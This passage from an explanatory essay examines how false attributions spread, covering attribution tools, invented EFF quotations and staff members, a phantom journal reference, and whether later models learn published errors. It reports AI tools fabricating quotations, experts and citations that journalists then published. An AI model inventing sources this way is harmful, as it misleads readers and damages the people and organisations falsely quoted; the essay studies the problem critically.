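A tool like this is well suited to checking misattributed quotations. If an OLMo model credits Hall's line to Voltaire, a user can check how many of the matching documents have his name beside it. If a quotation has no match, the user has good reason to suspect that the model composed it, though it could also be a paraphrase or translation of an existing text.

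A match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document influenced the answer. The model might have produced a common phrase without seeing that document, and it might have learned a fact from a document that expressed it in different words. The tool's creators warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the answer or evidence for it. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, exact matching is only one possible scoring function.

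Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the general problem "still largely unsolved". One obstacle is that companies selling access to models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Text matching also works for some facts but not for style. If a model wrote a speech in the manner of Reagan's aide Peter Hannaford without copying a sentence, text matching would find nothing. It can help explain whom a model credits, but it helps much less in identifying whose voice the model has adopted.

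Wührl and colleagues also point out that people want attribution for different reasons. A user checking a fact needs a reliable page, while a writer trying to build a reputation needs to appear by name. A chatbot that cites a Yahoo News copy of a newspaper article may meet the user's need but not the writer's.

### Invented experts at the EFF

False attributions like those in Rosenbaum's book can spread once someone publishes them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group that campaigns for digital rights, has documented many that used its name.

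In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer attributed a quotation to Corynne McSherry of the EFF and linked to an article she had never written. That September the EFF reported that the same journalist had used the quotation in two later stories. Another of his articles quoted a second staff member, Eva Galperin, from a document that did not exist. Both quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which suggests that they reflected a model's generic imitation of the EFF rather than how either woman speaks.

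The journalist, Markus Kasanmascheff, apologised and said he used AI tools for research and citations. He had noticed that they were especially prone to making up quotations from the EFF. This is probably because real news stories about surveillance and copyright often include a comment from the EFF, so a model that continues such a story will tend to supply one.

Sometimes the expert is invented too. The Arabian Post quoted Linh Nguyen, described as a privacy advocate at the EFF, but nobody there could remember such a person. In June 2026 the EFF listed five more nonexistent staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story that quoted a nonexistent executive director, Jared Cohen. The EFF could not say for certain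 whether a model or a person had made these people up.

The Tow Center, which had tested the search tools, has also had false information attributed to it. CJR describes a website that credited fake statistics to Tow Center reports that the centre had never published. Organisations with a good reputation on a subject are natural targets, for the same reason that people credit Voltaire with good lines about free speech that he didn't write.

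### A paper that nobody wrote

An invented source can accumulate citations that make it look real. In *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing investigated a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 in the *Journal of Scientific Communications*. Neither the paper nor the journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had used the reference as a formatting example in its instructions to authors. Nearly 400 published papers cited it, apparently because many authors had filled in a template and forgotten to delete the example.

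Language models make this kind of error easier to produce and harder to spot, though none was involved in this case. Elsevier's example was a single reference, unrelated to most of the papers that cited it. A model can make up a different reference for every paper, with a plausible title and the name of someone who works on the subject. Google Scholar also lists works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, so an author who searches for an invented paper may find an entry for it with a citation count.

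How far an error spreads depends on how many new copies each copy produces. If each leads to *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, one false attribution eventually produces

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

copies in total, including the first. With *r* at 0.9, that makes ten. If editors check enough quotations to halve *r* to 0.45, the total falls to 1.8. If *r* is above 1, the error keeps spreading until people run out of places to repeat it or someone corrects it. These numbers are invented, but they show why moderate checking can do a lot of good even if it misses many errors.

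A chatbot with web search can raise *r* without any new training if it finds the bogus article and quotes it to someone who publishes the answer. The same tools can spread a correction just as quickly, provided they find it.

### Whether later models repeat the inventions

A later model will know a published, invented quotation only if the quotation gets into its training data and the model learns it. Text on the open web is very likely to get into the training data, but whether the model will learn it is uncertain. Models are poor at recalling who wrote rarely cited papers, so a quotation that appears on three obscure pages will probably have little effect.

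There is good evidence that models can absorb other published errors. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), writing in The Conversation, studied the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". It seems to have come from a scanning error that joined words from two neighbouring columns of a 1950s article, and a mistranslation from Persian later helped it spread. GPT-3 completed passages with the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. This shows that a mistake in a corpus can survive through several generations of models, although the term is not an attribution.

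Nobody seems to have published a similar study of an invented quotation or expert. If a new model quoted a nonexistent EFF employee, that alone would not show that it had copied an earlier invention, because models trained on similar news stories could make up the same kind of quotation independently. A common name such as Sarah Chen could also easily turn up twice by chance.

A better test would compare models trained before and after the inventions appeared. Researchers could take the published fake experts, add a set of equally plausible names that nobody had published, and ask each model, without web search, where these people work. Suppose the older model places 5% of the published names and 4% of the unpublished ones at the EFF, and the newer model places 12% and 4% there. The gap would have grown from 1 point to 8, so publication would account for about 7 points. The unpublished names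 are included because newer models may also be more willing to guess.

Corrections will enter the training data too. Rosenbaum says the new edition of his book quotes Swisher correctly. But The New York Times had to print the fake passage to report that it was fake. A future model trained on the article may learn to associate the name with the words better than it learns the correction, which is also the risk with a denial of the Voltaire quotation.
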